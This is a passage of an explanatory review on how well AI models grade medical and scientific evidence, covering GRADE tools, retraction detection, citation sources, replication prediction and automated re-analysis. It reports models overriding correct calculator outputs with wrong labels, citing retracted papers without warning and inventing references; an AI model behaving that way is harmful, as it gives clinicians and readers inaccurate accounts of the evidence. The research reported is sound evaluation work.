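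| System | Separate judgments: DeepSeek | Separate judgments: GPT | Overall rating: DeepSeek | Overall rating: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaRigor | 80.2% | 81.6% | 55% | 70% |
| Codex CLI | 62.2% | 68.4% | 45% | 50% |
| OpenHands CLI | 60.6% | 68.8% | 35% | 51% |
| meta-pipe | 57.8% | 57.8% | 31% | 31% |

Codex CLI and OpenHands CLI are general-purpose agents that can write and run code. Meta-pipe is another system for automating reviews, but its scores don't change because its GRADE step is a fixed program that never calls the model. Its simple rules reach 57.8%, which makes MetaRigor's 80% look less impressive.

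As with the five domains of RoB 2, a system that gets 80% of the judgments right would get all five right only about a third of the time if its mistakes were independent. MetaRigor does better than that on the overall rating because mistakes can cancel out and because the model can give the right total even if one of its labels is slightly wrong.

The stronger model barely improved the separate judgments but raised agreement on the overall rating from 55% to 70%. It may be better at recognising when two problems overlap. Part of the gain is probably because some ratings with DeepSeek were missing. The average error with DeepSeek was 0.413 levels, calculated only for analyses with a valid rating. If all 100 analyses had had valid ratings, the 45 mismatches would each have been wrong by at least one level, and the average error would have been at least 0.45, so at least seven analyses must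 have had no valid overall rating.

Even with GPT-6.1 Terra, the system doesn't match a second human reviewer on this task. The two researchers agreed on 94.5% of their ratings before discussing the rest. Agreement was much lower in earlier studies of GRADE, perhaps because the two researchers here worked from the same prepared inputs. The 94.5% is also a plain percentage rather than a kappa.

### When the model overrules the calculation

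Much of MetaRigor's performance comes from its fixed rules. When Xie and colleagues gave some of the program's work to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreement fell from 80.2% to 68.8% on the separate judgments and from 55% to 46% on the overall rating. Removing the written instructions, which define each task and limit which facts the model may use, had a similar effect.

Without the program's rules, the model found 91% of the items that the researchers had marked as supporting a rating, compared with 83% for the full system. As with risk of bias in single trials, finding the relevant evidence did not ensure a correct judgment.

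In the version without written task instructions, the model used a calculator for imprecision eight times. It entered the right inputs and the calculator returned the right label each time, but the model then replaced four of the eight labels with wrong ones. In an analysis of stroke patients returning to hospital, the calculator rated the imprecision as serious. The model changed this to "not serious" because the confidence interval excluded the possibility of no effect, and did not account for the trials being too small.

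Eight calls are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the example suggests that giving a model tools may not be enough to fix its grading. A correct calculation helps only if the model can't override it, or at least has to give a good reason for doing so.

Mistakes earlier in a review can also make the certainty rating wrong. In a separate test on seven reviews, each system worked from its own extracted data and risk-of-bias ratings. MetaRigor got 64 of 114 facts about certainty right (56%) and Meta-pipe got 72 (63%), although a larger share of the facts Meta-pipe reported were wrong. MetaRigor's clear lead in the controlled test nearly disappeared when errors could carry over from earlier steps.

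One of these errors involved SELECT2, a trial of a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke. The reviewers wanted the 139 deaths within 90 days, but OpenHands CLI used the 86 deaths in hospital. The numbers were in the paper, so a simple citation check could have missed the error, but a certainty rating based on them would be for the wrong outcome. With fewer deaths, the estimate would probably also look less precise.

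### What people still have to decide

The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes seven principles for it: compliance with current GRADE guidance, transparency, human oversight, decision rules, ease of use, understandability and continuous improvement.

The developers first wrote decision rules for every domain, based on official guidance, and had GRADE expertise available to validate them. A first version is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and user interface before seeking formal approval. They plan to add generative AI features later. The rules should make the tool more consistent than a chatbot, but they can't supply the judgments they take as inputs.

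Gordon Guyatt, one of the main developers of GRADE, lists many of those judgments. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, reports that his own group's work on an AI tool has shown how much a reviewer must specify and check. Each choice can change the rating, as the magnesium trials show:

| What the reviewer must specify | How it could matter |
|---|---|
| Where the baseline risk comes from | If only 5% of people would start taking sleeping pills anyway, a risk ratio of 0.75 means 1.25 fewer per 100 instead of 5. |
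| The threshold for an important effect | The interval is too wide to show that magnesium prevents at least 2 cases per 100, but it does exclude an increase of 2 per 100. |
| A fixed-effect or random-effects model | If the trials disagree, random effects will give a wider interval. |
| How much biased evidence is too much | If high-risk trials carry 55% of the weight, a reviewer with a limit of 50% would rate down and one with a limit of 60% would not. |
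| Which subgroups should benefit more | If reviewers predicted that magnesium would mainly help people with a deficiency, they may be able to explain why the trials disagree. |

The reviewer must also specify the original question and decide whether an estimate is so close to zero that the rating should be about "little or no effect" instead of a benefit. Guyatt wants AI tools to justify all their key decisions so that a person can check them, and describes the goal as "AI facilitated rather than AI taking over".

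Guyatt wrote this in January 2026, and models have improved since then. A better model could propose a sensible threshold or find a good source for the baseline risk. But some of these choices depend on what patients care about, so two reasonable panels could reach different grades without either making a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps with sleep usually specifies none of this, so the chatbot has to make the choices itself, and a one-word grade such as "low" doesn't show what they were.

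### Grading a claim without seeing the studies

Models have much less information when they see only a claim. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 open-weight models in June 2026, including Llama 3.3 70B and MedGemma 27B. Each model read a short medical claim and rated the strength of the evidence for it as high, moderate, low or very low.

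The median accuracy was 22.2% without examples and 21.8% with eight examples, compared with 25% for random guessing. Six models are excluded from these figures because, without examples, they gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the required format. The other models' stated grades had almost no correlation with the reference grades.

Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether information about the grade was present inside the models. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. The study recorded the activations at the end of each claim and used them to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the claim's grade. For each grade, the probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, then it picks the most likely grade. The probe was trained on 14,425 graded claims, and its median accuracy on 3,093 new claims was 47%.

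The probe results don't establish that the models represent the strength of the evidence internally but fail to report it. One reason is that 25% is a misleading baseline. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so answering "low" every time would score 48.5%, slightly more than the typical probe.

The probe did pick up some information. The area under the curve is a better measure for uneven groups like these. It shows how well a classifier ranks claims with a given grade above the others, with 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect ranking. The median probe scored 71.8%, but a classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in the claims, without any language model, scored 78.9%. Adding activations from any of the 22 models made the word-based classifier worse.

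The signal therefore came largely from the wording of the claims. Certain topics and phrases were more common in claims with particular grades, and the probe could learn those patterns without assessing the strength of the evidence. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the best score.

The probe also failed when the grading system changed. The study combined grades from three systems, two of them run by American task forces on preventive care and community health. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two systems and tested it on the third, the median score was 52%, close to chance. This suggests the probe had not learned to recognise strong evidence in general.

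The reference grades are another weakness. About 96% of them came from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically scores trials for risk of bias. The study ranked the trials by this score and labelled the top group "moderate", the middle group "low" and the bottom group "very low". These labels rank single trials against each other rather than rating a body of evidence, as GRADE does. An expert who saw only a sentence about a trial's findings would also struggle to guess where the trial ranked.

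The "high" grade is even odder, because about three quarters of the claims that have it describe medical practices that later trials overturned. The study kept the grade that the evidence seemed to deserve before those trials. A model that took the later trials into account could reasonably answer "low" or "very low", but the study would count that as a mistake.

Tayebi Arasteh suggests using probes or similar text classifiers to flag weakly supported claims for doctors to check. The median probe was 70.6% accurate at this. Flagging every claim would have been more accurate, because 73% of the test claims counted as weakly supported.

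The models' poor ratings are still a reason not to trust a grade an open model gives without reading the studies. But the ratings are weak evidence of how well the same models would grade evidence they could read. The study also didn't test closed models, such as those from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may have learned more about the research behind well-known medical claims.

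## Do models notice whether a source was peer reviewed or retracted?

Language models that answer from memory usually fail to identify retracted papers, even famous ones. Models that search the web have a better chance because they may find the retraction notice, but in tests from 2025 many still used retracted papers without warning the reader.

To judge a paper's risk of bias, a model reads it and reasons about its methods, but the text often doesn't reveal whether the paper was peer reviewed or retracted. That status can also change after the model's training ends. Elsevier retracted the French hydroxychloroquine paper in December 2024, so the training data of a model trained that autumn could not include the retraction. Copies of the paper saved before then carry no warning.

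### What models remember

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked about their retraction status. Thelwall chose papers that had attracted a lot of online attention and been retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Even so, GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%.

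All three models missed the same 125 retracted papers. They often explained that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that they were relying on the text instead of recalling the retraction.

When a model did recognise a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason. Gemma 3 correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted but attributed the retraction to data fabrication and problems reproducing the data. According to the journal's notice, the paper misdescribed the measurements, the data processing and the origin of the materials.

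False alarms were rare. Thelwall ran the same test on 34,070 articles in good standing, and the models wrongly called an article retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers (0.11%). About 47,000 other answers were missing or in the wrong format.

Even at this low rate, most of a model's warnings would be false, because retractions are rare too. Suppose a model checks 100,000 papers, of which 100 are retracted. At the average rates in Thelwall's test, it would correctly flag about 15 of the retracted papers and wrongly flag about 110 of the others, so nearly nine in ten warnings would be false.

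The models couldn't determine a paper's status from its flaws either. Thelwall asked them whether the articles in good standing contained clear errors in their methods, and they flagged 58% to 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. A manual check of 30 articles found only two in which the alleged error was plausible and substantial.

Chatbots may also use an author's reputation to guess whether a paper was retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has an exceptionally large number of retractions. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of these. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers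 by other people named J. Boldt.

### Retracted papers in training data

These failures may occur partly because training data often includes a paper but not its retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three, including 48% of those in health and biology. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

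Claude, an AI model, did the checking for this study, with very little human review. Gracia also doesn't show that any chatbot's answers come from peS2o, and models train on many other texts, including news reports about retractions.

A clear label might solve much of the problem. Gracia showed five models the original and officially corrected versions of passages from European laws and asked which version applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time. When the prompt gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. Gracia didn't repeat this test with retracted papers.

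The label should ideally include the reason for the retraction, because a retraction doesn't always mean that the finding is wrong. A plagiarised result, for example, may still be true. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%.

Researchers miss retractions too. In *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, Mohasel Arjomandi (2026) found that 2.1% of 10.5 million biomedical papers cited a paper that a journal had already retracted. That rate isn't comparable with chatbots' failure rates, because most chatbot tests deliberately asked about retracted work.

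### Do systems that search check without being told?

Some models do, but it depends heavily on what their search returns. For *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote questions from the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers, such as which study had found that a certain treatment might help with brain tumours. The questions didn't mention retraction. In early 2025, ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in 46 or 47 of them (the paper gives both figures). Grok 3 used them in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one, mostly because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

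This was a fairly easy test. The team had found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so any system that looked up a paper's PubMed record would have retrieved the warning.

Tools built for researchers did worse. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) tested four tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. In June 2025, Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions.

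Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August it cited only five retracted papers. The improvement appears to have come from the added data rather than from the model becoming a better judge of research. But no retraction database is complete. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, avoids calling its database comprehensive, and publishers mark retractions in many different ways.

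In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the French hydroxychloroquine study. They first asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and only then asked whether the paper was retracted, and why.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers used without warning in topic overviews (of 15) |
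|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The low numbers in the last column don't prove that a tool detected the retraction, because the tool may not have found the paper. The scoring was also strict. An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" but didn't mention its retraction counted as wrong.

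In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, compares a widely discussed retraction with an obscure one to examine why tools succeed or fail. Deep research agents from OpenAI and Google flagged both without being asked, relying on a Retraction Watch post for the obscure one. Ai2 ScholarQA caught only the famous one, probably because other articles discussed it. Another tool, Undermind, caught only the obscure one. In its records, only that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

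Tay also uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised it without a warning. Two papers are too few to rank the tools, and all of these products have changed since 2025. But the PDF test suggests that models may not mention a visible retraction label if the user asks only for a summary.

Benchmarks could reward systems for checking. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a retraction-aware score:

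score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

A report with 40 supporting citations would score 0.975 if one of them was to a retracted paper and the report gave no warning. Because retracted papers are rare, nearly every system would score close to 1 on ordinary questions. The score is more useful on topics where many papers have been retracted.

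### What kinds of source do AI systems cite?

Most citations in everyday answers don't go to research papers at all. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put 20 mental health questions in English to three free products in June and July 2026, repeating each question several times. They sorted nearly 11,000 citations by the kind of organisation behind the website:

| Type of source | ChatGPT | Google AI Overview | Perplexity |
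|---|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | 26% | 14% | 21% |
| Commercial health sites | 23% | 26% | 18% |
| Academic sites and journals | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Charities and advocacy groups | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| Nonprofit hospitals | 9% | 15% | 15% |
| Wikipedia and similar | 6% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Social media, forums and video | 2% | 8% | 1% |
| News | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The mix of sources depended on the question. Academic sources made up 57% of citations for questions about how well a treatment works. Commercial sites had their largest share, 34%, for questions about medications, where a website may have the most to gain from a sale. Adding "List your Sources" to the question changed each type's share by no more than about two percentage points.

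Official sites were also prominent across a wider range of subjects. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the citations to the 25 most-cited websites, 33% went to government sites, 15% to Wikipedia, 15% to academic sites and 9% to social media. But those 25 websites received only 24% of all citations, and the systems cited most other sites just once.

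The same study found that about 16% of the cited pages it could read were probably written by AI, including 28% for Copilot and 7% for ChatGPT. These figures may be too low, because the detection program missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. A page written by AI can be accurate, but readers can't easily tell whether anyone checked it.

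The type of website is only a rough guide to the quality of its evidence, because a government page may summarise a careful systematic review and a journal may publish a case series of six patients.

### Does the model or the search engine choose?

According to *Web search in Latin America* (2026), a language model may turn one question into several searches, send them to a search engine and then reorder the results. A poor source can therefore appear because the model searched for the wrong thing, the engine ranked the page highly or the model picked it from the list.

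AI search systems return many websites that ordinary search engines don't. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries on six AI search systems and on Google and Bing. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% came up only in the AI systems and 38% in both kinds of search. Overall, the AI systems' sources were no more credible than the traditional engines'. This comparison can't separate the effects of how the AI systems rewrite queries from those of how they choose among the results.

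Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the product from that of the model by sending the same questions to models through the companies' developer interfaces. The mix of sources barely changed for Perplexity but changed a great deal for OpenAI. Of GPT-5.4-mini's English citations, 71% were to government sites and none were to commercial health sites, compared with 26% and 23% for ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model runs the free version of ChatGPT, so the difference could come from the model or from the software around it.

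Some errors look more like search problems. When Nguyen and colleagues asked about anxiety medications, one answer cited Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise alongside a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic.

The best evidence that models have preferences of their own comes from an experiment that kept the search results fixed. Song, Park and colleagues (*Source Preference in the Wild*, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for research papers, products and hotels. They showed the models each list of results repeatedly, rotating it so that every item appeared once in every position. They then compared items from different websites that met exactly the same user requirements.

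Every model preferred some websites and avoided others. In searches for papers, GPT-5.6-Luna chose results from ScienceDirect, Elsevier's journal platform, about 18 percentage points more often than results from an average source. Llama 4 Scout showed no clear preference for ScienceDirect.

These preferences could outweigh relevance. Song and colleagues paired items where only one met an extra requirement, and looked at cases where the model selected just one of the two. If the item that failed the requirement came from a preferred website and the other came from a website the model tended to avoid, the model typically chose the failing item 68% of the time. With the websites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Hiding the websites' names weakened the preferences, and putting a preferred website's name on an item made models choose it more often.

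Song and colleagues measured whether results matched the request, not how good the studies were, so their experiment can't show whether the favoured sites had stronger evidence. Favouring a reputable journal site could still be a sensible shortcut when a model sees only a title and a snippet.

Popularity may also influence the choice. Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers lower, but that the famous paper's 40 or more citations helped it overcome the penalty. Citation counts measure attention, which a bad paper can also attract, as the hydroxychloroquine study did.

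Comparing an agent's references with those of experts doesn't fully solve this problem. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked agents to write reports on the subjects of 100 published literature surveys. In July 2025, 38.5% of the references from OpenAI's deep research agent also appeared in the experts' survey, compared with 14.5% for Google's. Google's agent cited about three times as many sources, so each agent found roughly four or five matching papers per report. An agent that chose the most famous papers might do well on this test, since experts tend to cite those too.

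### Preprints and predatory journals

A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before peer review. A predatory journal charges authors to publish and claims to review their papers but does little or no checking. A good grader would treat preprints, papers in predatory journals, and ordinary journal articles differently.

Counts of the types of sources AI systems cite don't show whether the systems notice peer review or retraction. Nguyen and colleagues put PubMed, university websites and scholarly publishers in one category. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) likewise counts journals and research repositories together as "academic". A system could switch from citing journal articles to citing preprints without changing its score in either study.

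Excluding preprints would make a chatbot's evidence safer in some ways but more out of date. The journal version of Wu and colleagues' study of medical citations, for example, came out fifteen months after they ran their tests, when companies were already replacing the tested models. In an epidemic, even a few weeks' delay could affect how doctors treat patients.

Peer review is also a weak guarantee, as the *BMJ*'s test of its reviewers and the hydroxychloroquine paper showed. A preprint of a large randomised trial with a published plan can be much stronger evidence than a small peer-reviewed study.

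The case for citing a preprint is weaker when journals have already published several good studies on the question. A preprint may have had no outside check, and its results can change between versions. A chatbot that cites one should therefore call it a preprint and check whether it has been revised or withdrawn.

Predatory journals are harder to detect from the paper alone, because the journal claims that reviewers approved the paper. Outside records can help. Mohasel Arjomandi tested ways to predict which biomedical papers journals would later retract. Citing one retracted paper raised the chance of retraction from 0.035% to 0.27%, but 84% of the papers later retracted cited no retracted work. During a wave of retractions in late 2023, the journal's retraction rate was a far better predictor. A model would have to look up that rate, and a new predatory journal may not have retracted anything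 yet.

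## Can models tell which findings will hold up when repeated?

Automated systems can predict somewhat better than chance whether a finding will hold up in a new study, but it isn't clear that they beat a simple forecast from the original study's p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect). Language models can also re-run a study's statistics and usually reach the published conclusion. Their quality scores for papers correlate with experts' scores, but neither ability shows that a model can tell which findings are true.

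These three tasks are easy to confuse. For the invented magnesium trial of 120 adults, they would look like this:

| Task | What the grader does | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting replication | Estimates the chance that a second trial, with new participants, would also find that magnesium helps | The finding is probably not a fluke |
| Re-analysis | Runs the statistics again on the data from the original 120 people | The reported result follows from the data |
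| Quality scoring | Rates the paper's rigour, originality and importance | Expert reviewers would probably think well of it |

If the magnesium group happened to include more good sleepers, every re-analysis would find the same twelve-minute benefit, but a second trial might find none. SCORE, a large American research programme, tested claims from the social and behavioural sciences in several of these ways. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the measures were only weakly related to one another.

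### How well people predict replications

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price estimates the probability that it will. Alternatively, small groups can discuss each claim, and their members' estimates are then combined. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared both methods with the results of 37 replications. The market correctly predicted 73% of the results, and the groups correctly predicted 68%.

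With so few replications, the 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from about 57% to 85%. The Center for Open Science reports 76% and 78%, but these come from the best-performing of several metrics.

Traders in prediction markets tend to be too optimistic about which findings will replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on classic findings about social behaviour and decision making. The prices implied that 70% would replicate, but only 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, compared with 0.58 in pooled data from earlier markets.

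### What the p-value alone can predict

A forecast that uses only the original p-value may do better than these markets. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding replicated and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the finding replicates and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

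*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates how likely a finding with a given p-value is to be significant again, in the same direction, in a replication of the same size. Its forecasts had a lower average squared error than prediction markets on replications in economics, psychology and social science.

A finding with a p-value of 0.05 has only a 10% to 25% chance of holding up when repeated, depending on which of three fields it comes from. In experimental economics, the most replicable of the three, a p-value of 0.01 gives a 40% chance, and an 80% chance requires a p-value below 0.00006.

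If an estimate with a p-value of 0.05 were exactly right, half of all same-size replications would fail to reach significance by chance. But such estimates tend to be too high, as van Zwet and colleagues found for Cochrane's trials. Only 17% of replications will succeed if the true effect is one standard error, compared with 52% if it is two. If a field's findings at this p-value were split evenly between the two, the average would be 34%, which happens to match the estimate for randomised trials in economics.

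A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% probability that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%.

### Automated predictions

SCORE also funded three automated systems for predicting replication. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that the systems failed to distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't. Their developers had designed them to predict experts' opinions, which may have limited their accuracy.

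A public competition has since tested newer methods. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) gave each team the text of a claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. The results improved sharply in the second round, then fell back in the third:

| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
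|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (November 2025) | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 (March 2026) | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 (August 2026) | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

Before the second round, the teams received the first round's outcomes to train on. In the second round, 78% of the claims they rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 33% of those they rated least likely. The gap was still substantial in the third round (61% and 29%), but the teams were too confident about the claims they rated highest.

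The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams may have expected findings to replicate as often as in the earlier rounds, when the rate was nearly ten points higher. The third-round claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour. A grader that has learned how often findings replicate in one field may be overconfident in another.

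The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says models must consistently beat a Brier score of 0.20 to be viable for evaluating research. A forecaster who was always 72% confident, and right 72% of the time, would score about 0.20. The human prediction market's accuracy was close to 72%.

These results count only each team's best-scoring set of predictions, so they probably make the automated methods look slightly better than they are. The published results also don't separate language models from other methods or include a forecast based only on the p-value. The teams usually had the p-value, so some of their success may have come from it rather than from any judgment about the research.

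### Simulating the participants

Another approach is to have a language model stand in for a study's participants. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, using 14 studies that an earlier project, Many Labs 2, had repeated with people. Nine of the 14 had replicated.

In one study, participants imagined buying a cheap item or an expensive one and said whether they would travel 20 minutes to another shop to save $20. People were more willing to travel for the cheap item. Researchers put questions like this to GPT-4o and three small open models, collecting 1,000 simulated responses for each experimental setup. They counted a significant effect in the same direction as the original as a prediction that the study would replicate.

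The headline result is an F1 score of up to 77%, from Mistral 7B. Here, precision is the share of studies predicted to replicate that did, and recall is the share of replicable studies that the model identified:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mistral 7B produced usable responses for only 11 of the 14 studies. Its published scores imply these counts:

| | Replicated with people | Did not replicate |
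|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B predicted success | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B predicted failure | 2 | 3 |

Mistral 7B's precision was 5/6 (83%) and its recall was 5/7 (71%), for an F1 of 77%. But predicting that all 11 studies would replicate would have given a precision of 7/11 (64%), a recall of 100% and an F1 of 78%. Mistral 7B was right about eight studies, compared with seven for the constant prediction.

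One test on 11 studies can't establish that a method works. If Mistral 7B had missed one more replicable study, its F1 would have dropped from 77% to 67%. It classified eight of the 11 correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy runs from about 39% to 94%. Its F1 was also among the best from 15 combinations of model and temperature. Two combinations scored 80%, but each on only five studies.

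Simulated people also vary too little. At low temperatures, a model may give nearly the same answer 1,000 times, which makes a tiny difference between two groups look enormous. Saynova and colleagues found standardised effects as large as 21.6, while none in the human studies exceeded 2.0. When the answers didn't vary at all, the researchers couldn't calculate an effect and counted the study as a predicted failure to replicate. Raising the temperature added variety but also produced more nonsense.

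### When the model may already know the answer

The results of Many Labs 2 had been public since 2018, so they could have been in the models' training data. That data may also have included many descriptions of the discount experiment, so a model playing a shopper may give the answer that textbooks report. A high score might then reflect memory rather than an ability to predict.

One check for memorization is to compare a model's performance on outcomes published before and after its training data ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) does this for forecasts of events other than replications. If a model is much more accurate on the earlier outcomes, or gives probabilities much closer to 0 or 1, it may be remembering the answers. The comparison is imperfect because newer questions may also be harder.

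It is safer to test models on unpublished outcomes, as the Center for Open Science did in the first round of its competition. The deadline for the second round was in January 2026, before SCORE published its main replication results in April, so memory probably doesn't explain the improvement between those rounds.

A chatbot that recalls a failed replication should mention it when someone asks about that finding. But models often failed to recall retractions, so a reader can't assume that they will recall failed replications. A good score on famous studies is also weak evidence that a model can judge a magnesium trial that nobody has repeated.

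### Running the original analysis again

Re-analysis is closer to what language models do well, since it mostly involves reading files and writing code. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested models on re-analyzing 180 published studies. Each model received a claim, the paper and a dataset, and had to choose an analysis, write the code and report whether the data supported the claim. The researchers repeated this five times per study.

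They compared effects using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If the time people take to fall asleep has a standard deviation of 25 minutes, the twelve-minute magnesium effect is a *d* of 0.48. To pass the strict test, the model's average estimate had to be within 0.05 of the original, which is 75 seconds in this example. The looser test allowed a difference of 0.20, or five minutes.

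| Model | Within 0.05 | Within 0.20 | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 58% | 81% |
| GLM-5.1 | 31% | 55% | 83% |

These figures exclude studies for which the model never produced a usable effect size. Claude Opus 4.7 had 11 of these out of 180, and counting them as failures lowers its strict result to 22%.

A miss didn't always mean the model had made an error. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the models analysed data from a replication, where the true effect may have been different. Competent analysts also differ on which participants to include and what to adjust for.

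For 82 of the studies, the team could compare Claude Opus 4.7 with people who had analysed the same claims. The model came within 0.05 of the original result in 40% of studies, compared with 28% for the people. On the looser test, the model scored 65% and the people 66%. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of studies and the people in 83%.

That doesn't make the model the better analyst, because the people could choose any defensible method, while the model was instructed to follow the paper's methods. The model's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human analysts' estimates.

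The larger problem is that the test rewards agreement with the paper. A model that confirmed every claim without opening the data would reach the "same conclusion" 100% of the time. Researchers would need papers with known errors to find out whether models can catch mistakes. Alizadeh et al. report that giving coding agents the original paper slightly improved their performance but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. They could also nudge the agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the claim.

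In Holtdirk and colleagues' test, telling Claude Opus 4.7 to be sceptical made little difference. The model agreed with the original conclusion in 77% of studies, compared with 82% when the prompt told it to expect the claim to hold up. Removing the methods section left the strict result at 24%, and it was 22% when the model saw only the abstract. The claim and the dataset seem to have guided the model's analysis more than the paper's account of the methods.

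The team excluded 20 of the 6,300 runs because of errors it found by reviewing every effect size above 10. In nine of these runs, the model reported a rank-sum statistic of 15 as if it were a z-score, which produced an effect size of about 40,000. In another nine, the conversion to Cohen's *d* used the wrong degrees of freedom, and in the other two, the model reported an implausibly large z-score. The review could have missed similar mistakes that produced believable numbers.

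Memory seems to have played a small part. When it wasn't given the data, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to recall 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published one. Training on a paper could still have helped the model choose an analysis.

People don't necessarily reproduce more results with a model's help. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, and teams that worked with ChatGPT reproduced 91%.

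A chatbot usually can't rerun the analyses in the papers it cites, because the data aren't available. The SCORE project found data for 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science. When researchers had shared both data and code, others could at least approximately reproduce 91% of the papers they tested. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figure was 38%.

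### Scoring papers as an expert would

A model can score a paper's quality from its title and abstract, without seeing any data. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026) had models including ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash score 2,780 medical, health and life-science papers. The scale, taken from the UK's national research assessment, runs from one star ("nationally recognised") to four ("world leading").

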